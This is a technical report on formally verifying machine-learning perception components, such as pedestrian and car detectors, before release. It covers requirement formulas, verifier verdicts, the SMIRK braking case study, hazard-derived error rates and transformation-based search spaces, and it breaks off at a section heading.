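# Turning a safety requirement into a mathematical problem that supports the release of software with machine-learning components

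## The task and the terms it needs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets its specification. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine always stops and produces the factorial of its input.

A machine-learning component, written f from here on, learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An example is a network that recognises cars in camera images. Before software containing f goes into use, someone has to show that f meets a safety requirement, which is a statement in ordinary language of what f must do, or never do, to keep a hazard acceptably unlikely. One way is to turn the requirement into a formula that a program can prove or refute, and to use the result as evidence for the release.

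### From a sentence to a formula

Any driver understands the requirement "the camera must still recognise a car when frost covers the lens", but nobody can prove it as it stands. It doesn't list the pictures it covers or define a measure of frost, and "recognise" could mean the label "car", a box drawn around the car, or a label with enough confidence behind it. Turing could compare his routine with the mathematical definition of the factorial, but "there is a car in this picture" has no such definition, which Albarghouthi points out is why people use learning for the task. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues also note that image classifiers have no formal specification in the usual sense, and that the ideal standard is the label a person would give.

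The sentence is no easier to refute. If a tester produces a photograph in which f misses a frosted car, the developer can answer that no driver would have seen a car through that much ice either, and nothing in the sentence settles the dispute. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) show pictures of cars altered in eight ways, including by adding frost. People have no trouble recognizing the cars, but ResNet50, a well-known classifier, missed the car in three of the eight pictures. They propose using human judgment as the standard, so that a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the component's.

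To get something that is definitely true or false, the requirement needs two companions. The search space is the set of all inputs that the formula covers. It consists of test data (labelled items that the developers kept out of training) together with every permitted transformation of them. The correctness condition is the test that an output must pass. With these in hand the general formula is:

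for every i from 1 to n and every c in Cᵢ: Qᵢ( f( T(xᵢ, c) ) )

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n test items, such as a daylight photograph of a parked car. T is the transformation, such as a program that draws frost over a picture, and c is its parameter, which may be a single number (how thick the frost is) or a long list (how much each pixel changes). Cᵢ is the set of permitted values of c. It has the index i because the same setting can affect different pictures differently. Hu and colleagues note that brightening hides objects in a picture that is already bright but makes them easier to see in a dark one. The limit of Cᵢ can be set by the human-tolerated range, which is how much a picture can change before people's own answers get measurably worse. f(T(xᵢ, c)) is the component's output for the altered picture, and Qᵢ is the correctness condition for item i. For the parked car, Qᵢ is "the label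 is car"; for an empty road, it would be "the label is not car".

Most of the literature writes the same requirement with a precondition P on the input x and a postcondition Q on the output f(x). *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives it as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))". The formula above joins n statements of this form with "and", one for each test item xᵢ, where P(x) means "x is a permitted transformation of xᵢ".

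### Holds, counterexample, unknown

A verifier is a program that tries to prove the formula or find a counterexample, which is an input in the search space whose output fails the correctness condition. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) labels a verifier's three possible results "holds", "violated" and "unknown".

A toy component is enough to produce all three. Let the only test picture be a single pixel of brightness 0.4, and let frost darken it, so that T(x, c) = x − c with c anywhere from 0 to 0.1. The component computes two internal values, 2x and x, and subtracts the second from the first to get a "car score". (Nobody would build it like this, but real networks are full of internal values that depend on one another.)

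Suppose the correctness condition is a score of at least 0.35. At c = 0.1, the pixel is 0.3 and the score is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is too low. These values are a counterexample. The verdict includes them, so anyone can check it by running the component on them.

If the required score is lowered to 0.25, the verdict can be "unknown". The altered pixel x lies between 0.3 and 0.4, so 2x lies between 0.6 and 0.8. A verifier that keeps only these ranges, and ignores that both values come from the same pixel, can show only that the score lies between 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The lower end is below 0.25, but the verifier has found no actual input with a score that low.

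It helps to split the pixel's range in half and repeat the calculation for each half. For pixels from 0.3 to 0.35 the score lies between 0.25 and 0.4, and for pixels from 0.35 to 0.4 it lies between 0.3 and 0.45. Both halves pass, so a few subtractions are enough to reach the verdict "holds" for infinitely many values of c.

Verifiers often report that a property holds by printing "UNSAT", short for unsatisfiable. The tool searches for a counterexample, and UNSAT means that none exists. The tables in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) contain many UNSAT results, each for a property that holds.

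### Why test accuracy is weaker evidence

Ordinary testing runs f on finitely many inputs and counts the correct answers. In the earlier toy component, the required score is 0.35. A tester who tries c = 0, 0.02 and 0.04 gets scores of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36, so the test accuracy is 100%, even though every c above 0.05 fails.

More test points would have exposed that, since half the range is bad. They help much less when c is a long list. One of Albarghouthi's examples is an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each of which may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the image file distinguishes the usual 256 grey levels, every pixel has at least 26 permitted values, and the number of permitted variants of that one image is more than 1,100 digits long. No test run can cover more than a tiny fraction of them, which is what Liu and colleagues mean when they call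 the input space effectively infinite. Testing can refute the formula with a single failure but cannot prove it.

Test accuracy is also an average, which can stay the same even when the component misses individual cars. Hu and colleagues define their requirement using averages, so that accuracy on the altered pictures must be no lower than on the originals. In their illustration, ResNet50 labels one of three original pictures correctly, and two of six after a change of brightness. Its accuracy is one third in both cases, so it meets the requirement. The formula would be false for the same pictures, because four of the six are counterexamples. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish the risk of misclassification, which is a probability over all inputs, from the safety of an individual decision.

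Sampling also leaves a margin of error. Hu and colleagues tested ResNet50 on pictures with added noise, in 200 batches of 50, and estimated a drop in accuracy of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. They could not rule out a real drop at 95% confidence, so the component failed.

Testing is still necessary. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, says that formal verification gives guarantees that testing does not, but that it scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these rarely have an analytical form. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies and found continuing problems with scale and little real-world validation. A proof gives strong evidence about a narrow region of inputs. Tests on new data from the road give weaker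 evidence about any single image in that region, but they include inputs that the formula leaves out.

### Soundness and completeness, at two levels

A verdict of "holds" supports the requirement only if the formula captures the requirement and the verifier is right about the formula. Either condition can fail without the other, and the terms "sound" and "complete" apply to both. Each cell of the table defines one term for one condition and gives a case that violates the definition.

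| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation (the complete formula) | If the formula is true, f meets the requirement over the inputs that the formula claims to cover. Violation: the requirement concerns every amount of frost up to 0.3, and the formula covers only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. | If f meets the requirement, the formula is true, so every counterexample is a real violation. Violation: the requirement concerns only the label "car", and the formula also demands an unchanged confidence score. |
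| Verifier (the program) | It never reports "holds" for a false formula. Violation: a program tries 10,000 frosted pictures, finds no failure and reports "holds". | Given enough time and memory, it always settles the formula. Violation: a program computes ranges for the outputs, as in the toy example, and gives up when they are too wide. |

The left column shows what a verifier's answer of "holds" implies about the requirement. If the verifier is sound, the formula is true. If the formulation is also sound, the requirement is met over the region in question. If the formulation is unsound, even a flawless verifier proves the wrong statement, and improving the verifier will not reveal the error.

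Engineers often give up completeness on purpose. Many networks contain the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that a solver for linear arithmetic cannot represent exactly. Albarghouthi replaces it with boxes. For example, for inputs between 0 and 1, the formula permits any output between 0.5 and 0.73. The true output always lies inside the box, so a proof remains valid, but a counterexample may rest on an output that the network never produces. Running the real component on the reported input reveals such false alarms.

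The same trade-off applies to verifiers. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), methods that push ranges through the network layer by layer are sound but not necessarily complete, while branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier ones as the toy example did, can be both. According to *FAME* (2026), the methods that need less computation can return "don't know" on properties that are in fact true. A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if given enough time. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. A complete verifier can therefore still run out of time on a particular formula, and for a release decision that result counts as "unknown".

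Readers who move between papers should check the vocabulary each time. Writing on bug-finding tools often uses "sound" for "no false alarms": every bug the tool reports is real, though it may miss others. A tool can be sound in that sense and useless for proving that a component is safe. Even within neural-network verification, usage varies:

- *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reserves "sound" for verifiers whose proofs are valid and whose counterexamples are genuine, whereas Liu and colleagues place the second demand under completeness.
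- *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) equates completeness with "no false positives", counting an alarm as a positive. *FAME* uses the same phrase for soundness, because there the positive is a certificate.
- *Formalizing the Soundness of the Encoding Methods of SAT-based Model Checking* (2020), on the automatic checking of systems that move from state to state, has one soundness theorem for the answer "true" and another for "false".

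The important question is what we can conclude when the tool reports "holds" and when it reports a counterexample. The rest of this report uses the definitions in the table.

### The region and the order of the work

A system also has operating conditions, the declared circumstances in which people may use it, such as all public roads of a country in any season. The formula does not cover all of them. A frosted car on a street that nobody photographed is not T(xᵢ, c) for any i and any permitted c, so the formula can be true while f mislabels that car. Adding transformations widens the region but still leaves some inputs out. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will meet in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition, so the common approach approximates them by small regions around known data items. They describe regions around training data, whereas the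 regions here are around held-out test data. A formula built on test data can therefore be sound only for the region it defines. Any claim about the operating conditions as a whole also needs a statistical argument about how well the test items represent them.

The work starts with the requirement, because the hazard behind it determines which changes to the input matter. Applying those changes to the test data gives the search space. The correctness condition can be set only after that, because what counts as a correct output depends on how far the input has changed. A formula combines the search space and the correctness condition, and a verifier checks it. The verifier's result must then be checked to confirm that the formula matches the requirement and that the proof applies to the software users will run. Whatever part of the result holds up informs the release decision as one piece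 of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

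## Deriving a requirement for the component from a hazard of the system

A hazard, such as a car hitting someone, belongs to the whole system rather than to the network that labels pictures. The developers therefore have to work out which of the component's errors could lead to the hazard, and how many of those errors the rest of the system can tolerate. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a road sign that means "stop" but was missing from the training data. The network misreads the sign, and the car may fail to stop. But if the network mistakes it for a different sign that also means "stop", the car still stops and the error does no harm.

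*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) derives a component's requirements from those of the system. For instance, the requirements for a classifier of British road signs follow from those of a self-driving car meant for the UK. The developers name the hazard, write a system requirement that rules it out, and decide what share of that requirement the component must meet. They then state that share in measurable terms and specify the conditions under which it applies.

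### SMIRK's requirements

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its code and complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), so anyone can follow each step.

A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep their speed and direction. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images unlike the training data, as well as implausible detections such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

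The system requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In a workshop, the team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for no reason ("ghost braking"), which can also be fatal and which the driver cannot counteract. The team assigned both hazards to the pedestrian recognition component, which includes the safety cage.

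The "if" half of the system requirement became a requirement for the component to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is below four seconds. The "only if" half became a requirement to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. This second requirement does not cover false positives that do resemble the training data, so only the numerical limit on false positives applies to them.

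The numerical requirements apply to pedestrians on or close to the road, again when the time to collision is below four seconds.

| Requirement for the component | Reason given for it |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy | The threshold comes from an example in AMLAS, a method for building safety cases. The team checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. |
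| Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | An earlier study by Henriksson and others inspired it. |
| Produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images, within 80 m | The same study inspired it. |
| In 99% of sequences of five images, miss no pedestrian within 80 m in more than one image | The team adapted it from a 2020 study of pedestrian detection at crossings by Gauerhof and others. |
| Place pedestrians within 80 m to within 50 cm of their true position | The team adapted it from the same study of crossings. |
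| Process at least 10 images a second in the simulator | Reacting faster would hardly shorten the braking distance. |

The four-second threshold comes from an older braking system whose design SMIRK follows, and the team confirmed it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80 metres in the table. However, the operating conditions also allow a pedestrian to run towards the car at almost 15 km/h. Together they then close about 94 metres in four seconds, and while the pedestrian is between 94 and 80 metres away, the only numerical limit that applies is on processing speed.

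The requirements also need to be checked against each other, because a detector that only just meets the 93% requirement for single images could fail the 99% requirement for sequences. If it misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, and the misses are independent, only about 95.8% of five-image sequences contain at most one miss. To reach 99%, the miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3%.

None of the stated reasons is based on a tolerable number of collisions. The checks on the 93% figure show that a detector can reach it, but not that a 7% miss rate is safe enough.

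Borg and colleagues add four robustness requirements for pedestrians within 50 metres, none of them with a numerical target. The component must perform as required in every situation within the operating conditions, and it must identify pedestrians in any upright pose and whatever their size or appearance. The requirement on situations comes from the study of crossings, and the one on pose comes from AMLAS. Reviewers added the requirements on size and appearance when they inspected the requirements document. The pose requirement covers only upright pedestrians because the team did not design SMIRK for people who are sitting or lying on the road.

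The operating conditions are just as narrow, covering single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The frosted lens from the previous section would fall outside these conditions, so SMIRK's requirements do not apply to it.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a general form for such requirements, which he takes from earlier work with colleagues:

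for every input i: A(i) implies G(i, M(i))

A is the set of assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the system, M(i) is the output for input i, and G is the guarantee the output must meet. For SMIRK, A could be "an upright pedestrian is within 80 metres, in clear daylight, with less than four seconds to collision", and G could be "the reported position is within 50 cm of the true one".

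G limits the error instead of prescribing the output because, according to Burton, nobody can write down the correct output for every possible input, except in trivial applications. For a camera, that would mean listing the right answer for every possible arrangement of pixels. A limit on the error makes this list unnecessary, and two detectors that report slightly different positions can both meet the limit.

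To write down A and G, developers must also make decisions that an ordinary sentence leaves open. For Burton's example, "detect a pedestrian in the road", they must define what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the component must detect one, and how much of the person may be hidden. They must also decide how many wrong classifications in a row the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Guarantees can also limit error rates, require stable outputs under small changes such as different lighting, or require confidence scores to match how often the component is correct. If a detector gives many objects a score of 0.8, about 80% of those detections should be correct.

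The formula from the previous section is a special case of this form, with the correctness condition Q in place of G. Burton does not expect anyone to prove the general version for all inputs that a real system could meet. He instead proposes an acceptance criterion that requires the output to satisfy G with at least a chosen probability among inputs that satisfy A. Calculating that probability requires knowing exactly how often each input occurs in operation. Nobody knows this, so developers estimate the probability from a measured failure rate.

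This affects which requirements can become a correctness condition. SMIRK's 50 cm limit applies to each image separately, so it can serve as Q. The 7% miss rate describes a collection of images, so no single image can violate it. But a developer could check whether the formula holds for each test item and count how many items pass. The result is again a rate, but each item now represents a region of inputs instead of one image.

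The assumptions need their own evidence. When A is false, the implication is true whatever the component does. For example, if someone is lying on the road, SMIRK can drive on without breaking a contract that covers only upright pedestrians. Burton therefore asks for a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation.

### From missed frames to crashes

A tolerated error rate should be derived from the hazard. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe that safety cases usually state requirements for the whole vehicle, while tests measure a detector's performance on single images, with no argument connecting the two. They make this criticism of the study of crossings from which SMIRK's team later took several requirements. That study goes from "stop if a pedestrian is crossing" to "locate pedestrians within 50 cm" without a general method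 for deriving the second requirement from the first.

Their own method uses hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. To put an upper limit on the probability of a crash from one pattern, they multiply three numbers: how often the situation arises, how often the component makes those errors in it, and how often the errors then end in a crash. The sum of these products over all patterns, plus an allowance for any patterns that the analysis missed, must stay within a risk budget for the component.

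The worked example is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a detector that processes laser scans at ten frames a second. Physics and simulation showed that, in the worst case, a braking interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, leads to a collision. The car also has tracking software, which loses a vehicle only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 5 + 9 = 14 missed frames.

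An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If p is the probability of missing the vehicle in one frame, and the misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses is

sum over k from 14 to 55 of C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

On driving data from Karlsruhe, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. With the higher rates, the formula gives about 1 approach in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones. Weighting these results by how common each type of scene is gives just under 1 in 10,000. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, which brings the bound to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

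The car travels only 1.11 metres in a frame, so even this small figure adds up over distance. One crash in 10,000 approaches, with an approach every 500 metres, is about one crash in 5,000 kilometres. The true rate may be much lower, since the calculation assumes that every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash, but a bound this high would hardly justify a release.

Almost nine tenths of the bound comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed fewer vehicles there. The sample of 67 frames is so small that the margin for error is larger than the measured rate. Testing on more crowded scenes could therefore lower the bound considerably without changing the detector.

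The calculation also works in reverse. If the budget allows one crash in a million approaches, then under the same assumptions the detector may miss the vehicle in at most about 5.4% of frames. This limit is derived from the hazard, unlike SMIRK's 93%.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if a car looks unusual, a detector that misses it once will probably keep missing it. If there were one stopped car in 1,000 that the detector never recognised, the probability of 14 misses would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated bound. A proof that covers every permitted variation of a picture does not rely on independence, but it covers only the cars in the test data.

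### Requirement encoding

Ashmore and colleagues use "requirement encoding" to mean turning a requirement into both tests and mathematical properties. For SMIRK's 50 cm limit, a test can run the component on stored images with known pedestrian positions and count the images in which the error exceeds 50 cm. A corresponding property is that the error is at most 50 cm for every test image and every permitted change to it.

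Whoever encodes a requirement has to know the domain, because requirements leave much of their intent unstated. For a self-driving car, Ashmore and colleagues consider robustness to weather more meaningful than robustness to image contrast. Contrast is easier to write as a formula, so someone without knowledge of driving might well choose it.

Knowledge of the model also matters. In the guidance page *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson give the examples of overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data, and of vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. SMIRK's detector is another example. It belongs to the YOLO family of models, which divide an image into a grid, let each cell propose boxes around possible objects, and then remove duplicates. Someone unaware of this might write a formula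 that requires one particular cell to find the pedestrian. The formula would be false whenever a neighbouring cell found the person instead, even though the component had met its requirement.

Ashmore and colleagues list the mapping from requirements to a model's features as an open problem. Verifiers can prove that a model's decision stays the same within a small region around an image, but the size of that region gives little indication of which real changes the system can tolerate. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the mapping is so hard because people describe operating conditions in terms of weather, roads and traffic, but the possible combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite.

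### From network outputs to the system requirement

A network takes in numbers and produces numbers, whereas a requirement is about metres and pedestrians. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore surround the network f with an encoder, which turns real-world data into numbers, and a decoder, which turns the output back into something meaningful. Together, these three parts form the component that the rest of the program uses. The proof then has three steps:

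1. The network has property A.
2. Any network with property A, combined with this encoder and decoder, gives a component with property B, which is stated in real-world units.
3. Any component with property B makes the whole program meet the system property.

A network might report the distance to a pedestrian as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 100 metres. Property A is that the output is within 0.005 of the correct value. The decoder multiplies the output by 100, so property B is that the decoded distance is within 50 cm of the true distance. The last step is to show that the braking software leaves enough room for an error of 50 cm.

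A verifier for neural networks usually handles only step 1. If the decoder multiplied by 200 by mistake, property A would still hold for the network, but the component would report a pedestrian 50 metres away as about 100 metres away. A proof of step 1 would not reveal this mistake, because it is in step 2. Steps 2 and 3 apply to any network with property A, so after retraining the developers need to repeat only step 1, provided that the encoder, the decoder and the rest of the program stay the same.

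Even with a correct encoder, the network accepts numbers that correspond to nothing in the real world, a problem Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. Their example is an input that can only be "yes" or "no", encoded as 1 or 0. The exact condition for the verifier is "x = 0 or x = 1". Each such "or" makes verification take much more computation, and 20 yes/no inputs give more than a million combinations. Engineers therefore usually write "x is between 0 and 1", which also allows values such as 0.97 that mean neither yes nor no.

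A proof over the wider range is still valid, because the range includes both 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 may be a false alarm. Running the network on that input will not show that the alarm is false, because the network really does give the wrong output there. The developers have to determine whether the encoder could ever produce such an input. Cordeiro and colleagues found only one existing attempt to automate the translation between the two levels, a specification language called Vehicle.

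### Signs that a requirement is not ready

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) recommends defining a component's mandatory properties, and studying whether anyone could prove them, while the developers are still describing how people will use the system. SMIRK's requirements contain examples of three faults worth looking for at that stage.

- The requirement states no conditions. "Identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance" does not list the appearances that count. SMIRK's simulated data contain eight human figures, and a costume or a large umbrella might or might not fall under the requirement.
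- It names no measurable output. The component must reject input that "does not resemble the training data", but without a measure of resemblance nobody can tell whether it has wrongly accepted an image.
- It gives no tolerated error. "Perform as required in all situations" adds no limit of its own. Read literally, "identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios" allows no misses at all, whereas the numerical requirements allow 7%.

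A version of the appearance requirement that avoids these faults might read: "For each of the eight figures, standing upright between 10 and 50 metres away in clear daylight, with clothing of any brightness from half to twice the original, the reported position is within 50 cm of the true one." This version is much narrower than the original requirement, so the team would need other evidence for the pedestrians it leaves out. They would also still have to justify the range of brightness.

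## Building the search space from test data and transformations

The narrower version of SMIRK's appearance requirement is about people, distances and clothing, but a verifier works with pixel values. The search space must therefore be a set of pictures that a formula can define, and it should contain the pictures the requirement is about.

### Why realistic pictures have no formula

Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, point out that any grid of colour values from 0 to 255 is technically an image. Most such grids are noise, and nobody can write down a condition that picks out the rest. Trying to do so would also be circular, because a formula that identified every picture with a pedestrian and gave the pedestrian's position would already be a perfect detector, so nobody would need to train one.

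Leaving the condition out does not help. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that the verifier always finds counterexamples when every pixel may take any value. Experts reject these counterexamples because they are too unlike anything a car's camera would record (some have no texture at all).

This is why the search space consists of regions around test items. Each test item is already realistic, and its label gives the right answer. The disadvantage is that any gap in the test data is also a gap in the search space.

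### Items, changes and ranges

The simplest option is to give every test item its own region. If "no change" is a permitted value of c, any item that f already gets wrong makes the formula false. A team can drop such items, but its claim then covers only the items that f got right before any change.

Regions can also surround groups of items. Grese and Pasareanu, in the guidance page *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe DeepSafe, which sorts data into clusters with a single label each and verifies a region around the centre of each cluster. They expect these regions to be larger than those around single points. However, the centre is an average, not a recorded input. Averaging may be harmless for lists of sensor readings, but the average of twenty photographs of cars is a blurred image. A shared label among the known points also does not guarantee that every realistic input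 between them should have that label.

Hu and colleagues choose transformations using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards in computer vision. They look up a transformation in three steps, identifying where in the vision process it acts (light source, medium, object, observer or algorithm), which property it affects there, and how it changes that property. Defocus blur, for example, changes the focus of the observer (the camera) and matches entry 1018. A transformation counts as safety-related if it matches an entry in the checklist.

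The full checklist has 1,470 entries. Hu and colleagues removed entries that cannot be represented by changing a single image, which are those about the algorithm, the number of observers and the passage of time. This left 954. They then took 50 transformations from two collections of image-processing code and found that 45 were safety-related, of which 31 can produce a continuous range of images. Because several transformations can match the same entry, Hu and colleagues used only one per entry, which left eight: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and changes to the RGB colour values.

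This procedure filters out transformations unrelated to any hazard, but it cannot reveal hazards for which the collections contain no transformation. Eight transformations with one checklist entry each leave 946 of the 954 entries unrepresented, though many of those may overlap or be irrelevant to a particular product. A team preparing a release would still have to go through the checklist from hazard to transformation and give a reason for each entry it leaves out. Entries about changes over time need other evidence, because a formula about single pictures cannot describe a lens that slowly frosts over.

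The permitted range of c determines how much the formula covers, and human performance can set its limit, as the next section explains. Even a small change in the range can affect how many failures a check finds. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) checked a network that steers a car. Widening the permitted rotation of the picture from 2 degrees either way to 3 raised the average number of failing variants per picture from about 1,360 to about 3,570.

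Separate proofs for two transformations do not cover both at once, and a frosted lens and poor light can easily occur together. For a combination, c becomes a list with an entry for each transformation. T must also fix their order, because brightening a picture until some pixels reach the maximum and then blurring it gives a different result from blurring it first. Pei and colleagues combined smoothing, brightness and sideways shifts, and found more failures than multiplying the numbers for the single transformations would give. The number of combinations also grows quickly. At their settings, these three transformations have 9, 200 and 400 distinct values, which gives 720,000 combinations.

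T is only a model of the real change. Pei and colleagues imitate fog by laying a ready-made mask over the picture and varying how strongly they smooth the mask. They found hundreds of failures this way. But real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, which a flat mask cannot reproduce, so a proof with this T would only cover pictures altered by this mask.

### Too large and too small

Even when T and its range are settled, the formula may describe the altered pictures inexactly. Suppose a picture has two pixels with brightness 0.6 and 0.2, and a change of lighting adds the same amount b to both, with b anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. The component computes the score x₁ − x₂ from the altered brightness values x₁ and x₂, and this score must exceed 0.1. The component meets the requirement because (0.6 + b) − (0.2 + b) = 0.4 for every b.

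Suppose the formula lets the two pixels vary independently, x₁ from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0 to 0.4. These ranges permit x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, where the score is 0.0, so the verifier reports a counterexample. This is a false alarm because x₁ = 0.4 requires b = −0.2 while x₂ = 0.4 requires b = 0.2, and no change of lighting darkens one pixel while brightening the other.

The opposite error occurs under a different requirement, such as |x₁ − 0.63| > 0.01. A tester who tries b in steps of 0.1 gets x₁ values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. All five pass, because the closest to 0.63 is 0.6, which is 0.03 away. But every b from 0.02 to 0.04 fails, including b = 0.03, which makes x₁ exactly 0.63.

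Let R be the set of inputs that the requirement is about, and let S be the search space in the formula.

- If S contains all of R and more, it is an over-approximation. A proof over S covers R, but a counterexample may lie outside R. Too large a space costs completeness.
- If S is only part of R, it is an under-approximation. Every counterexample is genuine, but a proof leaves the rest of R open. Too small a space costs soundness.
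- If S overlaps R without containing it or lying inside it, neither verdict carries over to R without further argument.

For a release, making the search space too large is less dangerous than making it too small. A space that is too large produces a counterexample that someone can inspect and recognise as impossible, but a finding that the requirement holds looks the same whether the space is too small or correct.

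### A box around each pixel

The most common search space is a box, in which every pixel can vary independently by up to some amount ε. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) states the usual property, which is that the network gives the same label to a picture x and to every picture x₀ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel. It gives sensor noise as one reason to check this property, and the box suits that purpose because noise can affect each pixel separately.

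Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite earlier methods that proved this property for 97% of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figure was 50% at ε = 0.006. That is about one and a half brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is less than the change a passing cloud makes to a picture.

To cover a change of lighting, a box must be as wide as the largest change in any pixel, so it also contains the impossible pictures from the two-pixel example. Rotation is worse, because even a slight turn can move the edge of a black object across a pixel, and that pixel then needs almost the whole range from black to white. When every pixel along the outline has a range that wide, the search space includes pictures in which noise replaces the outline. The box is still sound if it covers every permitted change, but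 the proof usually fails.

### Listing every altered picture

VeriVis, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, can avoid both errors because computers store pixel positions as integers and pixel values as integers from 0 to 255. Many values of c therefore give exactly the same picture after rounding, and the tool needs to test only one value from each such group. Pei and colleagues call the tested values critical parameter values, and no new picture appears between two neighbouring ones.

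For brightness, where T adds c to every pixel, the critical values are the whole numbers. For rotation, VeriVis follows each pixel along its circle around the centre of the picture. The pixel moves to a new position only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. Each crossing gives one critical angle, and the full list contains the critical angles for all pixels.

The table gives the largest possible number of distinct pictures for an original of 224 × 224 pixels and the average time VeriVis took to check one original on VGG-19, an image classifier.

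| Transformation | Permitted range | Distinct pictures, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 3 directions | 3 | 1.1 s |
| Brightness | 100 levels darker to 100 brighter | 200 | 5 s |
| Contrast | 0.5 to 2 times the original | 32,512 | 225 s |
| Rotation | 2° either way | 95,496 | 715 s |
| Shear | 1% either way | 250,000 | 1,864 s |

VeriVis runs the component without inspecting its internals, so the size of the network affects only how long each run takes. Pei and colleagues could also check image-recognition services from Google and Amazon, but only for transformations with few variants. At a tenth of a cent per query, testing the rotations of a single picture would have cost about $95.

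In all, they checked twelve transformations on fifteen systems and found thousands of failures. They report that the systems passed for 31.7% of images on average, but this is the mean of four results for one network, MobileNet, on 100,000 test images: 28.5% for median smoothing, 34.6% for erosion, 31.0% for dilation and 32.8% for reflection. Each of these transformations has only three or four variants per image, so the mean doesn't estimate how many images would pass all 95,496 rotations. MobileNet's ordinary accuracy on the same images was 70.7%.

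The failures also show why a few well-chosen test values are a poor substitute for the full list. One picture failed at every smoothing strength beyond a threshold, so testing the strongest setting would have been enough, but the brightness values that caused failures followed no obvious pattern.

In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) argue that nobody can enumerate a continuous change such as rotation. If an attacker tries a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees, the classifier may pass at 30° and at the next angle, 30.00009°, and still fail somewhere in between. They disagree with Pei and colleagues because the two groups define T differently. In VeriVis, a rotation moves whole pixels to the nearest position, so the picture changes only at certain angles. Mohapatra and colleagues blend neighbouring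 pixels and don't round the results, so almost any change of angle alters the picture slightly.

Whether an enumeration is sound therefore depends on the rounding. If brightness in the two-pixel example comes in steps of 0.01, b has 41 possible values, and checking them all finds the failure at 0.03. But if the released software blends pixels or passes unrounded values to the network, the list omits some inputs that the network can receive.

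### The transformation as extra layers

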